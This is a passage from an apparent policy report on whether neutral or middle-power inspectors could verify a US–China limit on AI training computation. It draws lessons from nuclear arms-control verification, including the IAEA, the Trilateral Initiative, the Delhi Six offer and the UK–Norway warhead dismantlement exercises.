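US allies could also carry out inspections without being neutral between Washington and Beijing. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an International AI Agency that would set safety standards, monitor compliance and help countries share the benefits of AI. It would be modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that nuclear material has not gone into weapons.

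The agency would grow in stages out of existing cooperation. National AI safety institutes would first test new models and agree on methods, and governments would turn those methods into common standards at AI summits. The agency would then compare what companies had promised with what they had done, try out remote monitoring and eventually send auditors to the largest data centres. To protect trade secrets, the auditors might examine only randomly chosen chips or racks, looking for signs of tampering with the monitoring equipment.

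Belfield sees a good reason to include China, since countries in the same agency would be less likely to undercut each other on safety. But he thinks an agency of American allies without China is more likely, because the two powers are too hostile, Beijing objects to the American-led controls on chip exports, and Washington and its allies worry about Chinese espionage. The 2026 talks have eased the hostility a little, but not Beijing's objection to the chip controls.

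The allies could also offer a strong incentive to meet the agency's standards. Under a companion agreement, only countries that met them could import large quantities of the most advanced chips. The countries that dominate the supply of these chips, including Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, are all American allies or partners. China could in principle regain access by giving verifiable assurances, which Belfield considers better for China than the existing ban.

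Japanese and British auditors at an agency like this might find problems at an American developer that the American government had missed. But the agency would do little to support a limit between the United States and China, because it would have no access to Chinese data centres, and Beijing would have little reason to accept a clean report on an American one. If China later applied for chips, the auditors would be judging a country that their own governments had barred from buying those chips. Some likely members also belong to Pax Silica, an American-led grouping on AI supply chains.

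The objection behind Belfield's agency therefore differs from the one behind Forethought's plan. Belfield agrees that outsiders can inspect and that inspection is worthwhile, but he doubts that both rivals will join the same system.

### Middle powers put pressure on both

*Modeling the Geopolitics of AI Development* argues against siding with Washington, an approach it calls the "Vassal's Wager". A country that allies itself with a superpower is betting that its patron will build superintelligence first, keep control of it and avoid a major war. If each had an independent 70% chance, a figure invented for illustration, all three would happen only about a third of the time. Even then, the smaller country would have no recourse if its patron ignored its sovereignty.

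The pessimism comes from a model of the race in which access to AI outweighs every other influence on world politics. Once AI can do most AI research, the country with the best AI will also improve it fastest, so its lead can only grow until it can overpower every other country. A rival that foresees this may attack before it is too late, and if neither side stops racing, people may lose control of the AI.

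That is a strong assumption. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) concludes that the effects of such systems on international relations are very hard to predict, because both the technology and how societies will respond are uncertain. A government could still accept that the Vassal's Wager is risky without accepting the whole model.

The same researchers later designed an agreement through which middle powers could try to prevent superintelligence without waiting for either superpower. Its members would accept a system of verification, such as the rules on training, chips and research in MIRI's draft, and would press all other countries to do the same. They would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to countries outside the agreement and limit imports of those countries' AI services.

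The penalties would grow as a country outside the system did more dangerous research. Members would first tighten export controls, then impose targeted sanctions, then broad embargoes, and finally cut the country off from their economies altogether. In the most extreme cases, they would treat the research as an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right to use force in self-defence. The agreement would set out in advance which research triggered which penalty, so the superpowers would know what to expect. Members would act together, making it harder for the superpowers to single one out for retaliation.

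The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its population, so that no country had to confront a superpower almost alone. The population test is harder for the countries most often named as middle powers. The European Union, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia easily pass 20% of output, but together they have fewer than 800 million people, less than half of what the population test requires. They would need India or several other large countries to join.

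The more countries joined, the more others would lose by staying out. A superpower might eventually see that it could damage its rival by joining and leaving it isolated as the last holdout. The designers concede that this depends on timing. A government that thinks it is close to superintelligence may accept enormous economic losses for a chance at total victory.

The coalition would also be hard to keep together. Washington could offer one member a trade deal and threaten another's defence guarantees, and each might do better by leaving early. Heavy penalties for leaving could help, but probably only governments already convinced that superintelligence threatened their survival would agree to them.

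Supporters of neutral verifiers assume that Washington and Beijing will want a limit and that each will mainly lack proof that the other is keeping it. Supporters of the deterrence agreement doubt that the two will want one. If they are right, there will be no limit without outside pressure, and it is too early to discuss who should inspect.

The deterrence agreement is also hard to combine with neutral inspection. Suppose Canada has promised to sanction anyone who breaks the cap, and a Canadian inspector must decide whether an ambiguous Chinese training run stopped at 0.9 × 10²⁶ operations or 1.1 × 10²⁶. The higher finding would commit Canada to punishing China, so Beijing would suspect the inspector of serving Canadian policy. Washington might suspect the same of a lenient inspector, since a government that feared the cost of sanctions would have a reason to prefer the lower figure.

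The threat of force makes this worse, because an inspector learns where a data centre's power and cooling systems are and how to disable them. Few governments would reveal this to a country that had reserved the right to attack the building.

MIRI's draft also lets the inspecting powers punish violations, but it gives each side the same rights over the other, and neither has to be seen as neutral. A middle power has no frontier data centres to open for inspection in return. Countries might divide the work, with Switzerland inspecting, for example, while others threatened sanctions. The inspecting country would then have to stay out of the coalition, and the coalition would have to accept findings it didn't control.

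### The questions that divide these views

Most of the disagreement comes down to a few questions on which there is evidence:

- When have rival states let outsiders inspect them, and when have they insisted on inspecting each other?
- Can an inspector from a third country confirm what matters without learning secrets?
- What does checking an AI limit involve, and could a third party do any part of it better than the two powers?
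- Which chips, machines and expertise do middle powers have that Washington and Beijing would need?
- Have neutral hosts and mediators helped rivals reach agreements that they would not have reached alone?
- Would both governments believe that countries so closely tied to the United States were neutral?

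## When rival states have let outsiders inspect them

Arms control has the longest record of rival states checking on each other. The Alva Myrdal Centre, which studies nuclear disarmament at Uppsala University in Sweden, keeps a database of treaties signed between 1959 and 2015. These treaties contain 99 mechanisms for verifying compliance, such as a right to visit missile bases. In April 2026 about 60 arms control professionals, researchers and students spent two days searching the database for lessons about AI.

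*Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, 2026) sorts the mechanisms by who does the inspecting. It compares party-on-party inspection with *institutional inspection*, which is carried out by an international body that the treaty creates or that already exists.

| Who inspects | Bilateral treaties | Multilateral treaties |
|---|---|---|
| The parties themselves | 58 mechanisms (95%) | 20 mechanisms (53%) |
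| An international body | 3 mechanisms (5%) | 18 mechanisms (47%) |

If a US–China cap on computation followed this pattern, the two countries would inspect each other.

The number of members probably explains much of the difference between the columns. Two countries need only one arrangement to inspect each other, but the 193 members of the Chemical Weapons Convention would need 18,528, one for each pair, so they leave inspections to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague. In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026) give this as one reason for institutional inspection, and add that a neutral body's findings are harder to dismiss as politically motivated. Only the second reason applies to a deal between two countries, and it has rarely been enough for them to choose a neutral inspector.

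International bodies run nine of the 13 mechanisms for challenge inspections, which follow a suspected violation, but only 21 of the 99 mechanisms overall. One explanation is that a country finds it easier to admit a neutral team than its accuser. But most of these bodies belong to multilateral treaties, so the number of members may also explain the pattern.

The figures also count formal inspection rights rather than actual inspections. Andersson Sundén and colleagues write that countries have tended not to invoke challenge inspections against suspects backed by a great power. They propose that unusual computing activity should automatically trigger an AI inspection, so that no government has to make the accusation. An automatic trigger would matter even more if the suspect were itself a great power.

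### How much weight the numbers can bear

The teams had only two days for their research, and they disagree about the size of their own database. Andersson Sundén and colleagues count 33 treaties, while Chennery and colleagues count 31. Miars, Riley and colleagues (2026) also count 31 in *Trust but Quantify*, which uses the same data to score how strict each treaty's verification was.

A bigger problem is that many of the 61 bilateral mechanisms come from the same few treaties between Washington and Moscow. A single treaty can supply several mechanisms, such as visits to bases, checks at factories and the right to watch missiles being destroyed, so the data can count one decision to exclude outsiders several times. The 95% is therefore better evidence of how Washington and Moscow behave than of how rivals behave in general. China was not a party to those treaties and may behave differently.

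The database also contains only agreements that governments reached. It leaves out offers of outside inspection that one side refused, and treaties that failed because the two sides could not agree on an inspector. The data therefore can't show whether a neutral inspector would have saved a deal.

The teams made different recommendations based on the same figures. Chennery and colleagues would start with bilateral arrangements in which governments oversee AI labs, and prepare an international inspectorate for later. Andersson Sundén and colleagues want a new international organisation because they expect bilateral exchanges to be insufficient. They set aside the harder question of whether the United States and China would ever agree to one.

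### Inspectors at the factory gate

The United States and the Soviet Union preferred inspecting each other to admitting outsiders, as they did under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987. The treaty banned their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and each side sent inspectors to watch the other destroy them.

Each side also watched one of the other's factories. For 13 years, 30 American inspectors lived beside a missile plant at Votkinsk in Russia, as Andersson Sundén and colleagues describe. They watched every truck that left the gate to make sure none carried a banned SS-20 missile. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

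Each government must have expected the other's inspectors to learn whatever they could, but each accepted that risk in return for the same access to the other's plant. This weakens the argument that rivals need neutral inspectors because they fear spying, at least when the two sides have similar things to hide and to discover.

Third countries had a role in the INF Treaty as hosts. It covered American missile bases in five West European countries, including Britain and West Germany, whose governments had to let Soviet inspectors in. American companies now run large data centres abroad, so a cap on computation might need similar consent from the host countries.

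### Why nuclear inspectors mostly visit countries without the bomb

People who propose an outside body for AI often have the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in mind. It carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues. The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty requires every member without nuclear weapons to accept the agency's checks, known as safeguards, on all its nuclear material.

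A country first declares its nuclear material and the design of each plant that handles it. Each plant then keeps accounts of what comes in and goes out. If a plant starts the year with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 200 and ships 180, it should have 520 left. If inspectors find only 517, they have to judge whether measurement errors can explain the missing 3 kilograms. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kilograms as roughly enough for a bomb, so a gap that large would be alarming.

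Inspectors can't measure everything all the time, so they put seals on containers and cameras in storerooms. If a seal is intact at the next visit and the camera recorded nobody opening the container, they can rely on the earlier measurement. Otherwise they have to measure again. During a visit they count containers, compare them with the accounts and take samples. Most countries have also accepted an additional agreement that lets inspectors ask to see places the government has not declared.

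The director general of the International Atomic Energy Agency reports inspectors' findings to its Board of Governors, which has 35 member countries. The Board decides whether a country has broken its obligations and can refer the case to the UN Security Council. The United States and China have seats on the Board and vetoes in the Security Council, so an AI agency with the same design could report that one of them had cheated but could do little about it.

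These rules largely exempt the five countries that the treaty recognises as nuclear powers: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. Safeguards are meant to confirm that nobody has diverted civilian material into weapons, and there is much less point in doing this in a country that is allowed to have weapons. The nuclear powers have volunteered some material for inspection, but Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo point out in *Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* that these countries could withdraw it at any time. The agency inspects this material only when it has resources to spare, which it rarely does.

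The countries that open their nuclear plants most fully to the International Atomic Energy Agency include middle powers such as Japan, Canada and South Korea. The great powers mostly avoid inspection. The United States and China are the great powers in AI, so the agency's success in other countries is weak evidence that they would let it or a similar body into their data centres.

Some pairs of rivals have admitted outsiders. Argentina and Brazil, which had both run secret nuclear programmes, created a joint inspection agency in 1991 and let the IAEA in as well. By then their civilian governments had decided they did not want the bomb. In the Sinai, a multinational force with soldiers from countries such as Canada and Fiji has monitored limits on Egyptian and Israeli troops since 1982. The United States helped to create the force and supplied many of its people. Egypt and Israel both relied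 heavily on American aid, which gave the United States a kind of influence that no country has over both Washington and Beijing.

### The plan to inspect American and Russian plutonium

The United States and Russia came closest to opening their weapons programmes to an international body in the Trilateral Initiative, which they launched with the IAEA in September 1996. After the Cold War, both had plutonium and highly enriched uranium that they no longer needed for weapons, and the IAEA was to verify that this material never went back into a bomb.

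The initiative was meant to close the gap that voluntary inspection had left. Each country would choose what to submit but could not take it back, and inspections would be compulsory. The participants held nearly 200 meetings over six years to work out how to do this.

The main difficulty was that the mass, shape and composition of a warhead part are secret. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also forbids nuclear powers from helping other countries build weapons. According to *Verification of Nuclear Weapon Dismantlement* (Anderson, Beach and colleagues, 2012), some governments, including Britain's, take this to mean that an inspection must not reveal any design information to the inspector.

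This is the opposite of the argument that engineers from a country without a leading AI developer have little use for what they see. A Russian bomb design would be more useful to a country without a bomb than to the United States, which has its own. An American AI company's training methods might also be more useful to a country trying to catch up than to a rival that already knows most of them.

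The negotiators considered four points at which inspection could begin. The IAEA could wait until each country had processed the material to remove everything secret about it, but this would have been slow and costly. It could accept secret forms of the material without confirming that they came from warheads. It could confirm this, or it could follow each warhead from when it came off its missile, but either option would have put too many secrets at risk. The three parties chose to accept secret material without confirming its origin, so the inspectors could not have shown that anyone had dismantled a warhead.

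Even this required an *information barrier*, a device that measures something secret and shows the inspector only a yes or no. The device would check whether plutonium was present, whether it was the kind used in weapons, and whether there was more of it than an agreed minimum. For the second check, the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 had to be 0.1 or less, because plutonium from ordinary power reactors usually has a higher ratio. A detector identified the material from its gamma rays, and adding a neutron count gave its mass.

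The three parties also discussed how many stored containers inspectors should examine. Their informal standard was to look for changes affecting about 1% of the stock, since they thought a loss of that size could indicate something strategically important. If someone had emptied ten of a store's 1,000 containers, inspectors who opened about 205 at random would have a 90% chance of finding at least one empty container.

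### Why nobody put the plan into use

The initiative's experts built a working prototype of the information barrier. Their joint working group concluded in 2002 that no technical problem would prevent the IAEA from doing the job. But by then the administrations of George W. Bush and Vladimir Putin had decided to end the initiative.

Cliff and colleagues give several reasons. The United States wanted both countries to submit similar amounts of plutonium in similar forms. It planned to submit whole pits, the plutonium cores of warheads, but Russia wanted to melt its pits into two-kilogram balls first. Russia's representative at the IAEA, Mikhail Ryzhov, asked Moscow for permission to negotiate an agreement but did not get it. New leaders in both countries had other priorities. Washington and Moscow also signed a separate deal on disposing of plutonium in 2000, which drew away some of the political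 attention.

The IAEA and the two governments had not settled how the inspectors could trust the equipment. If the IAEA built the device, the governments might need 18 months to examine it. If the governments built it, the IAEA would have to check that it wasn't rigged. The most workable answer seemed to be for the governments to make several copies, with the agency taking one away to study and sealing the rest. They also hadn't decided what should happen if the device gave an unexpected result.

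An AI limit would face similar difficulties, including how to handle ambiguous evidence. Washington and Moscow did not let the inspectors in, even though they were discussing material they no longer needed. A cap on computation would require a larger concession, because inspectors would visit data centres that the United States and China were using to build their most valuable technology.

The initiative supports the case for building tools early, because governments can't adopt a method that nobody has developed. But it gives much less reason to hope that they will adopt a method once it works.

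### Six countries offer to monitor a test moratorium

The closest precedent for middle powers as verifiers comes from the 1980s. In January 1985 the leaders of Argentina, Greece, India, Mexico, Sweden and Tanzania met in New Delhi and called for an end to the nuclear arms race. Their effort was known as the Six-Nation Initiative, or the Delhi Six. Greece belonged to NATO, Sweden was neutral, and India had tested a nuclear device in 1974.

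On 24 October 1985, shortly before Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev met in Geneva, the six sent both men a joint message, published in the United Nations' *Letter dated 30 October 1985* (1985). The six asked them to suspend all nuclear tests for 12 months and offered to help them agree on ways to verify this. They also offered to set up verification on their own territories, which was feasible because distant earthquake stations can record the waves from an underground explosion. They were offering to act as both brokers and verifiers, although they added that the superpowers could probably find a satisfactory solution themselves.

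The timing suited Gorbachev because the Soviet Union had unilaterally stopped testing nuclear weapons in August 1985 and wanted the United States to do the same.

The six made a much more detailed offer when they met at Ixtapa, Mexico, on 7 August 1986. By then Ingvar Carlsson had taken the place of Sweden's murdered prime minister, Olof Palme, in the group. The full plan, included in the United Nations' *Lettre datée du 14 août 1986* (1986), would have sent their experts into both countries.

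| Where | What the six offered to do | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Test sites in Nevada, at Semipalatinsk and on Novaya Zemlya | Set up and run temporary earthquake stations, and help inspect the sites | Five to eight linked stations around each site |
| The rest of both countries | Place observers at existing earthquake stations | 20 to 30 stations in each country |
| Places with large chemical explosions | Help inspect them, so that nobody mistook them for nuclear tests | As needed |
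| Their own countries | Exchange data on suspected tests and publish yearly figures | All six countries |

In total, the plan called for 15 to 24 temporary stations at the test sites and observers at another 40 to 60 stations elsewhere. The six were ready to run it for an initial year while experts worked out a permanent system. They and both superpowers would receive all the data from the test sites and could analyse the data together. The superpowers could also exchange instruments for some of the stations, so the plan combined neutral monitoring with mutual monitoring.

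The six considered how a country might cheat. Large underground cavities and loose rock muffle the waves from an explosion, so they suggested special arrangements for areas that have them. Small natural earthquakes at a test site could be mistaken for explosions, so they wanted on-site inspections. With instruments close to the test site, they expected to detect explosions as small as a few kilotons, or even a few tons.

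The observers at existing stations would have done much the same job as a third-country engineer in a data centre, checking that the host used its instruments properly and reported all their readings. The plan did not require them to enter a weapons laboratory or look at a bomb. A neutral inspector is probably easiest to accept when most of the evidence is outside the secret site, and seismic waves are unusually good evidence of this kind.

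### What Moscow and Washington replied

Gorbachev's answer to the first message was encouraging but conditional. The Soviet ambassador to the United Nations, Troyanovsky (1985), forwarded it in *Letter dated 12 November 1985*. Gorbachev wrote that the superpowers' own monitoring equipment could already show whether anyone was testing. He added that if all countries agreed to ban tests completely, it would be possible to find other methods of verification, including those the six had suggested.

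A month later, Gorbachev (1985) went further in a letter to Reagan. He suggested that if doubts about verification remained, they could use the six's offer to help check a joint moratorium, without waiting for a worldwide ban. He also proposed letting American and Soviet observers visit the sites of suspicious events in each other's countries.

This is a rare case of a superpower's leader supporting verification by middle powers in a private letter to his rival. But he would have given up little. The Soviet Union had already stopped testing, and the offer he endorsed at that point involved stations on the six countries' own soil, where they could monitor tests without his permission. The United States would have given up much more, because it was still testing.

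Reagan preferred to invite the Soviets to inspect. According to a White House statement of 19 December 1985, he had invited Soviet experts to the Nevada test site to measure an American explosion with any instruments they thought necessary (Reagan Library 1985). In March 1986 he complained to Congress that Moscow had not responded constructively to his proposals (Reagan 1986).

Reagan repeated the invitation a week later with a date, the third week of April, and a method called CORRTEX, according to another statement in the Reagan Library (1986). Scientists lower a cable into a hole near the bomb, and the shock wave from the explosion crushes the cable from the bottom up. They calculate the explosion's power from how fast the cable shortens. Reagan promised to move toward ratifying two treaties from the 1970s if the Soviets accepted effective verification of this kind. The treaties limited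 underground explosions to 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb.

In their August 1986 letter, the six thanked Reagan for his replies and his specific ideas on testing. But he did not take up their plan to verify a moratorium, and he consistently refused to join the one Gorbachev had declared, as the Los Angeles Times' *New A-Test Proposal Sent to Gorbachev* reported.

Verification was his main public objection, but his administration also held that the United States needed to keep testing for as long as it relied on nuclear weapons to deter attack. Better monitoring could not have answered that second objection. A neutral inspector is useful only to a government that would accept a limit if it could trust its rival to comply.

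Less than two weeks after the Ixtapa meeting, Gorbachev extended the moratorium to 1 January 1987, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gorbachev Extends Nuclear Test Moratorium Till Jan. 1*. When he announced the extension, he pointed to the appeals from the six. Analysts at FBIS (1986), the US government service that monitored foreign broadcasts, thought he was trying to show that the decision had international benefits. The six had become useful to Soviet publicity, which can't have helped them look neutral to the United States.

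The United States kept testing, and the Soviet Union resumed in February 1987. In January 1988 the six instead proposed that the United Nations monitor a test ban, as NZPA-Reuter's *Disarmament call* reported from Stockholm.

### The superpowers measure each other's tests

The Joint Verification Experiment later that year was much closer to Reagan's plan. Soviet scientists measured an American nuclear explosion in Nevada in August 1988, and American scientists measured a Soviet one at Semipalatinsk in September. The two countries did all the measuring themselves, using the cable method at each other's test sites and comparing the results with recordings from earthquake stations.

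The experiment helped the two governments agree on how to verify the 150-kiloton limit. They completed new verification rules in 1990, and the treaties took effect that December, though both countries kept the right to test.

The choice of limit helps explain why they wanted to be at the site. Distant instruments can often show whether an explosion took place, which is enough to verify a complete ban, but verifying a limit of 150 kilotons requires knowing how big the explosion was. Estimates from a distance depend on the rock the seismic waves pass through, and American experts had argued for years about whether some Soviet tests had exceeded the limit. A cable beside the bomb measured the explosion's size more directly.

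A cap on computation resembles the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests more than a complete test ban, because the size of a training run is hard to judge from outside. An inspector would probably need instruments or records from inside the building, and in the 1980s the superpowers wanted their own people to do this kind of on-site work.

Moscow also let in foreign scientists who did not work for a government, but they were Americans, which made sense if the Soviets wanted to persuade Americans. In the summer of 1986 a private group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, set up earthquake instruments near Semipalatinsk under an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences. Three years later a team from the same group measured the radiation from a nuclear warhead aboard a Soviet cruiser in the Black Sea. Anderson and colleagues describe this as the first time foreign scientists had been allowed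 to take such measurements on an operational Soviet warhead.

The scientific work the six supported outlasted their offer to inspect. At Ixtapa they promised to take an active part in the Group of Scientific Experts, which was designing a worldwide system for detecting tests. Sweden had proposed the group in the 1970s, and Swedish scientists chaired it. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium (2019) credits the group with keeping the idea of a complete ban alive when it had little political support.

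Its designs helped shape the monitoring network for the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which has 337 facilities around the world. The network operates even though the treaty has still not taken effect, and the United States and China have signed but not ratified it. Middle powers therefore had more success developing a way to detect tests than persuading the superpowers to let them monitor a moratorium.

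### What would settle the question for AI

None of these cases shows how Washington and Beijing would respond to a serious offer to verify an AI limit, since no government has publicly made them one. The two governments could find out by repeating the Joint Verification Experiment with an AI training run in place of a nuclear test and adding a team from a third country.

The United States and China would each train a small model, with no commercial or military value, in a data centre on its own territory. American, Chinese and, for example, Singaporean engineers would all use the same instruments to estimate how many operations each training run had taken. Agreement between the three teams would show that the method worked. A second round would be the main test of the neutral verifier, because the rival would send no engineers and would have to decide whether to rely on the Singaporean estimate.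 Norway and Britain have tried something similar with a mock nuclear weapon, though they were not rivals.

Public support for outside inspectors would be weaker evidence, and its value would depend on which government gave it. Gorbachev already wanted both sides to stop nuclear testing, so his support for the six countries revealed little about how much intrusion he would accept. Xi has also been keener than Trump on AI safeguards, so Chinese support for a middle-power verifier might reveal equally little. American support would be stronger evidence, provided Washington also wanted the limit.

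A text negotiated by the two governments that gave an outside team some authority over them would be even more informative. They might inspect each other and call in a third country only when their measurements disagreed. Such a team would have far less to do than the IAEA or the six had planned, and neither government would have to give up its own inspectors. But both would have to agree in advance to accept the team's figure, even if they didn't like it.

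A refusal would also be useful evidence, because if either government barred third-country engineers from a training run that contained no secrets, it would be very unlikely to admit them to one that did.

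## How Norway and Britain tested inspection without revealing secrets

Norway and Britain have rehearsed an inspection by outsiders, using a harmless object in place of a nuclear warhead. In 2007 their scientists began to study how a country without nuclear weapons could confirm that another country had dismantled a warhead. Their project, the UK–Norway Initiative, was the first joint research on this question by a country with nuclear weapons and a country without them.

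The inspector must confirm the dismantlement without learning how the warhead works. The Non-Proliferation Treaty bans both giving and receiving help to build nuclear weapons, so if a Norwegian inspector learned too much, both Britain and Norway could be in breach. But an inspector who learns too little can't tell a warhead from a fake, so the host could dismantle a dummy and keep the real weapon.

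The United States had run into the same difficulty in the 1960s, in a study called Field Test 34. According to *The Disarmament Laboratory* (Plant, 2019), a critical history of British research on disarmament verification, the study concluded that inspectors would almost certainly have to learn something about a weapon's design before they could be confident it was real.

In 2005 Britain offered to work on the problem with a country without nuclear weapons, and Norway accepted. Four Norwegian research bodies joined Britain's Ministry of Defence and its Atomic Weapons Establishment, which makes British warheads. VERTIC, the London nonprofit that published Cliff and colleagues' history of earlier attempts, acted as an independent observer.

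### Dismantling an imaginary bomb

The planners invented two countries, Torland and Luvania. Torland had ten nuclear bombs of a type called Odin and had promised to dismantle them. It invited Luvania, which had no nuclear weapons, to verify that it dismantled one of them.

Norway played Torland, the nuclear-armed state, and Britain played Luvania, the state without nuclear weapons. They swapped roles partly as a precaution, since Norwegian hosts had no bomb secrets to reveal. The swap also let each country see the problem from the other's side. The exercises took place in Norway, in buildings that stood in for a weapons laboratory. A source of cobalt-60, a radioactive metal, replaced the bomb's plutonium core.

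The hosts relied on *managed access*, inspection under negotiated rules that hide sensitive things while letting the inspector confirm what matters. The British team first visited in December 2008 to learn the layout and negotiate the rules. Slides from the UK-Norway Initiative (2009) describe how differently the two sides bargained. The British arrived with a clear plan prepared over several sessions at home. The Norwegians tried to draw out the British position, agreed to things only "in principle" and referred questions to a higher authority.

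By the end of the visit, the two sides had agreed on the outline of an inspection, helped by the prospect of an information barrier, and thought they had settled most issues. But when the British returned in June 2009, they still had to negotiate over building plans, photographs and serial numbers before the monitoring could go ahead.

The fullest account of the June inspection is Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010), a working paper for a conference on the treaty. The inspectors' main task was to maintain a *chain of custody*, an unbroken record of where the bomb's core was, so that the hosts could not remove or replace it. They did this in several steps:

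1. They searched the dismantlement area for hidden radioactive material, using detectors for both gamma rays and neutrons because it is harder to shield a source from both.
2. They put seals on the inside of the area, and from then on monitored every person, tool and container that entered or left. The only exceptions were sealed containers that the hosts had declared to hold the bomb or its parts.
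3. They used the information barrier to check that the first container held the declared material.
4. The Norwegians took the bomb apart in stages over several days. After each stage, the inspectors used the information barrier on the container that was supposed to hold the core, and ordinary detectors on all the others to make sure they held nothing radioactive.
5. The core spent each night in a secured store, and its final container went to a store that the inspectors could monitor.
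6. At the end, they searched the area again to make sure nothing had stayed behind.

The inspectors did not need to look at the core. If it was in the first container, and nothing radioactive had left the area in any other container, the core in the last container had to be the same one.

The inspection depended on seals supplied by the hosts, who could in principle have kept duplicates and replaced a broken seal with a fresh one. To prevent this, the British covered each seal with glue containing glitter, which sets in a random pattern that is very hard to copy. They photographed the pattern, then later took a second photograph and switched rapidly between the two images, so that any difference would appear to blink.

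The Norwegian hosts took their own precautions, collecting the British inspectors' phones and watches, searching the inspectors with a metal detector and covering sensitive objects. Norwegian staff did all the measuring and sealing while the inspectors watched. The inspectors could take notes only on numbered pads, which the hosts checked afterwards.

### What the June inspection missed

Some of the problems were practical. Seals peeled off painted walls, and the vehicles were almost impossible to seal properly. The covers that protected the hosts' secrets could also have hidden a shielded container for smuggling material out. The Norwegians had too few escorts, so some inspectors could have taken measurements unsupervised. The British later thought that they had rushed to start work and should first have considered how the hosts might cheat.

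More fundamentally, the inspectors could not show that the object was an Odin bomb, which specialists call the initialisation problem. A perfect chain of custody shows only that whatever arrived in the first container ended up in the last. Torland supplied a partial history of the bomb, and a few inspectors saw its outer casing, but a host that wanted to fake a bomb could also fake its paperwork.

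The information barrier confirmed "plutonium" four times, though both teams knew the material was cobalt. Using cobalt was a reasonable way to test the procedure, but it did not show how well the device would have worked on a warhead. Both teams nevertheless reported high confidence that they had met their obligations. They also got on well, and Norway and the United Kingdom warned that friendliness between hosts and inspectors can build trust but needs limits so that inspectors stay detached.

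### A less helpful host

In December 2010 the two countries switched back to their natural roles. Britain hosted the inspection in a low-security building on one of the Atomic Weapons Establishment's sites, and Norway sent the inspectors, some of whom had inspected chemical weapons or nuclear material before.

This time the planners wanted friction, so they told the British to put security first, act as if they had never hosted an inspection, and respond to requests without volunteering help. The UK-Norway Initiative's *Further Research into Managed Access of Inspectors* reports the results.

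The Norwegians asked for building plans, permission to check the site's location by GPS, details of how the bomb's container was made and a chance to see all ten bombs. The British refused the first three requests. They allowed two visits to the room with the container, each for four inspectors and no longer than 75 minutes. The Norwegians expected to spend all 75 minutes in the room, but the British included the time it took to change into protective clothing.

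The two sides also tested a way for the Norwegian inspectors to trust seals supplied by their British hosts. The Norwegians chose two sets at random from the hosts' stock. They took one set away and pulled it apart to look for tampering. The British carried the other into the building in a clear plastic bag, which the Norwegians were supposed to keep in sight at all times. Both sides lost sight of the seals at times on the way, so the Norwegians could no longer be sure the seals on the container were the ones they had chosen.

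The inspectors saw the container and completed their visit, but they had low confidence in what they had learned. They could not work out how someone might remove material from the building or how the building fitted into the rest of the dismantlement.

The planners had changed the site, the roles and the task as well as the hosts' attitude, so the comparison with 2009 can't show how much the attitude mattered. But the 2010 exercise shows that a host can leave inspectors unsure without cheating or breaking any rule. American and Chinese data centre operators would have real secrets to protect, and would probably behave more like the hosts of 2010. Plant reports that Norwegian participants called the exercise a turning point because it convinced them that British worries about security were genuine.

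The low confidence of 2010 also led to research on what confidence is. From 2013 the two countries and King's College London ran six exercises with students from Egypt, Germany, Russia, South Africa, Britain and the United States. The King's researchers defined trust as a belief about another side's intentions, and confidence as a judgement based on evidence. In 2010 the Norwegians had good reason to trust the British but little evidence to go on. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), a second working paper by the two countries, concludes that verification must produce high confidence however little the two sides trust each other. The United States and China would have to meet this demanding standard without the goodwill that helped in 2009.

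### How the information barrier worked

The Trilateral Initiative had produced a prototype information barrier for American and Russian plutonium. Norway and Britain wanted to find out whether a country without nuclear weapons could help build one that both sides would trust.

In the joint design, a germanium detector measured the energies of gamma rays from a closed container, and an electronic unit compared them with those expected from the declared material. A green light meant the material was there, and a red light meant it was missing or there was too little of it. The unit then deleted the measurements.

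The inspectors saw only a light because the full measurements could reveal the exact mix of plutonium isotopes (forms of the same element with different masses), which a nuclear power may want to keep secret. The later version of the device therefore checked only whether the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 was above an agreed threshold, much as the Trilateral prototype had. With a threshold of 10 to 1, for example, samples with ratios of 12 to 1 and 20 to 1 would both produce a green light, so the inspector could not tell them apart.

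This version measured real plutonium, so the researchers could test it far more rigorously than the cobalt detector. In autumn 2012 they took it to a nuclear site at Dounreay in Scotland and, with European nuclear inspectors present, measured samples of several hundred grams each. They then improved the calculations and tested the device again in 2014 on standard plutonium samples.

The Trilateral talks had not settled how both sides could trust such a device, since each could benefit from tampering. The host could make it show green regardless of what was in the container, and the inspector could make it save the secret measurements to take home. Each side would therefore want to be the last to examine the device before use, but only one can be.

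Norway and Britain tried to reduce this problem by designing the device together and keeping it simple. Each country built a modular prototype from ordinary commercial parts. Inspectors could ask the host to replace any module, then take the original away to study. They could also examine every module after use except the one that processed the data, presumably because it might still hold traces of the secret measurements.

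Random selection, which the Norwegians used for the seals in 2010, can also make tampering risky. Suppose the host supplies ten copies of the device, and the inspectors randomly choose one to use and four others to take apart. If they can always recognise a rigged copy once it is in pieces, the host's best plan is to rig two of the ten, which gives it only about an 11% chance of getting a rigged copy into use undetected. The method is weaker if inspectors can miss tampering, which may be very hard to see inside a modern chip.

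The researchers also wrote the software in two programming languages to compare how easily an outsider could check each version. Ada is fairly easy for people to read, but another program must translate it for the machine. Assembly code is harder to read but much closer to the machine's own instructions, so there is less room to hide something in the translation.

From the start, the team expected it to be hard to convince officials without technical training that a device was trustworthy, even if the engineers were satisfied. A simple design was meant to help with this too, but each new function, such as the check on isotopes, made the device more complicated.

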